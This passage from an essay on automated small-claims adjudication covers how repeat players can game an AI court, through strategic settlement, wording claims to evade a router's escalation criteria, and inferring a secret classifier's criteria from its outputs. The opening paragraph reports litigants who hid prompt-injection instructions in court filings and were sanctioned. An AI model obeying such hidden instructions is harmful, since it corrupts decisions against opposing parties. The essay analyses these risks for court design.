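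A few litigants and lawyers have hidden instructions to AI systems in their court filings. A labor court in Brazil fined two lawyers for doing this, according to the OECD's *Lawyers Fined for Attempting to Manipulate Judicial AI System in Pará* (2026). A self-represented plaintiff in Connecticut tried something similar, and the judge revoked the plaintiff's right to file electronically, according to Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight*. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* reports that a person at the court noticed the text and that the court doesn't use AI to process documents. If the adjudicator were automated, there might be no human reader to notice such text.

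### Repeat players and unfavorable rules

A predictable automated adjudicator is most useful to parties that go to court often. Galanter (1974), in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, distinguished "one-shotters", such as accident victims, from "repeat players", such as insurance companies. Both care about the result of the current case, but a repeat player also cares about the rule that will govern its future cases, so it can settle cases likely to produce an unfavorable rule and fight those likely to produce a favorable one.

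Suppose a company keeps 100 deposits a year under the 1962 rule, worth $140,000. If a tenant challenges the rule with a 5 percent chance of success, the company faces an expected loss of $7,000 a year. Paying her $1,400 is far cheaper and ends the dispute, and she has little reason to refuse, because she gets everything she asked for. *Precedent Lost* explains that US federal courts develop the law only in actual disputes between opposing parties, and that other people's interest in a precedent isn't enough to keep a case going. If the company pays every tenant who raises the argument and keeps the deposits of those who don't, the rule could survive indefinitely.

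The company can also hide the question without paying. If it leaves the forwarding address out of its defence and relies on a painter's invoice, the router will treat the case as an ordinary dispute about walls.

Small-claims decisions usually set no precedent, but Galanter notes that a repeat player can play for rules even in a court that doesn't officially make them. The result of one case only has to influence the next in a way the repeat player can predict. A model that learns from its own docket meets this condition. If the company has 300 claims and settles the 30 in which the tenants have the strongest cases, the next version of the model will train on the other 270.

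Galanter called his essay speculative, and its evidence on selection is mixed. He cites figures from the 1960s and early 1970s showing that the US government appealed about a tenth of the defeats it could take to the Supreme Court, while its opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. The government won about 70 percent of its appeals, only slightly more than the two-thirds that appellants won overall. He also warns that few cases involve a dispute about the rules, and that employees may protect their careers instead of their company's long-term interests.

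Many later studies confirm the broader claim that repeat players are relatively successful, according to *The Two Motifs of "Why the Haves Come Out Ahead"*. Most compare organisations with individuals, so they can't show how much of the advantage comes from avoiding bad precedents. Settlements made to avoid such precedents are also hard to study, since repeat players often settle "with low visibility", as *Do the Haves Still Come Out Ahead* puts it. *Why the "haves" do not necessarily come out ahead*, a study of a British ombudsman scheme, tentatively suggests that large firms have less scope to play for rules where decisions are informal and hard to predict. That may not hold for an automated adjudicator, which would be much easier to predict.

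### Fees and sanctions

A $50 fee for claiming novelty would deter the second and third litigants in the table but not the first. But if the court waited two years to introduce it, the landlord would pay the fee to gain a delay worth $70. A tenant with the same phone-number argument over a $500 deposit would gain only $50, less than the fee plus her $5 of time, so she would stay with the machine. The fee therefore partly screens claims by how much money is at stake.

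The court could refund the fee when the judge finds a genuine question. A $50 fee would then cost the tenant with the $500 deposit $10 on average if she has an 80 percent chance of a refund, and would cost someone with a 10 percent chance $45. This is probably the best version of a fee, but the tenant still has to pay the $50 up front. The refund also depends on what judges currently think is a genuine question, so William Reynolds would probably have lost his fee in 1903.

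Sanctions work better against false facts than against bad arguments. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, show that people stop faking when the chance of detection times the loss if caught is at least the gain from faking. In their example, an applicant gains 0.4 by inflating his assets instead of earning a credential, and loses 2 if caught, so a 20 percent chance of detection is enough. More checking than that does harm, because audits sometimes accuse honest people. They also find that an organisation that doesn't bear this harm will prefer severe penalties and few checks.

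Such audits could help a court find out whether a tenant invented her text messages, but not whether she has a good argument for changing the law. Rule 11(b)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which resembles the California section quoted earlier, lets litigants rely on existing law or on a nonfrivolous argument for changing it. An argument isn't frivolous just because it loses, or because every precedent is against it. The committee that revised the rule in 1993 added that litigants need not label arguments for changing the law, but that courts should view labelled ones with "greater tolerance". A court that punished every unsuccessful novelty claim would discourage litigants from providing the labels its router needs.

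A judge has to read an argument to decide whether it is frivolous, which takes the time the sanction was meant to save. Rule 11 lets the court fine a lawyer, but not her client, for a frivolous legal argument. The court can still fine a tenant who has no lawyer. The rule's ban on filing papers to cause unnecessary delay fits the landlord better, because it concerns his purpose.

### Random review and a right to a human

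Litigants can't draft a claim to avoid random selection for human review. But at the German tax offices' rate of 2 percent, a company that hides a new legal question still has a 98 percent chance of an automated decision. Random review also can't reach a case that the company has already settled.

A right to a human on request would remove the need for false novelty claims. Like the free-text field on a German tax return, it wouldn't require software to judge the reason. But if going to a judge raises the chance of winning by two percentage points for the tenant who damaged the walls, it lowers her landlord's chance by two. So whenever the machine and the judge would rule differently on average, one side has a reason to ask for the judge. If requests were free, the machine would be left mainly with cases where it made little difference who decided. The AI Arbitrator creates the same incentive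 by requiring both parties to consent.

The court could limit each party to one free request for a human judge per year. That would cover nearly every tenant but only one of the company's 300 claims. A landlord could try to get around the limit by putting each building in a separate company.

### Secret criteria and the duty to give reasons

Litigants would find it harder to word their claims to trigger or avoid escalation if they didn't know the criteria. But Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy is "not a robust solution", because information leaks and outsiders can often work out how a classifier decides from its results. Secrecy would give repeat players another advantage, because a company with 300 claims a year can vary its wording and see which claims go to a judge, while a tenant with one claim can't.

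Secrecy also conflicts with the duty to give reasons. In *Van de Hurk v. the Netherlands* (1994), the European Court of Human Rights said that the right to a fair trial obliges courts to give reasons for their decisions, though not a detailed answer to every argument. That case wasn't about routing, but the same concern applies. A tenant who learns only that the system didn't select her claim for a human judge has no way to argue that it should have.

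The case for secrecy is strongest for fraud checks, such as the signs of editing that software looks for in photographs, and much weaker for the legal grounds for escalation. If the court announces that a challenge to the 1962 rule goes to a judge, some tenants will copy the argument from a website, but it may apply to them too, since their landlords may also have had their phone numbers. The court would do better to publish those grounds and plan for the extra reviews.
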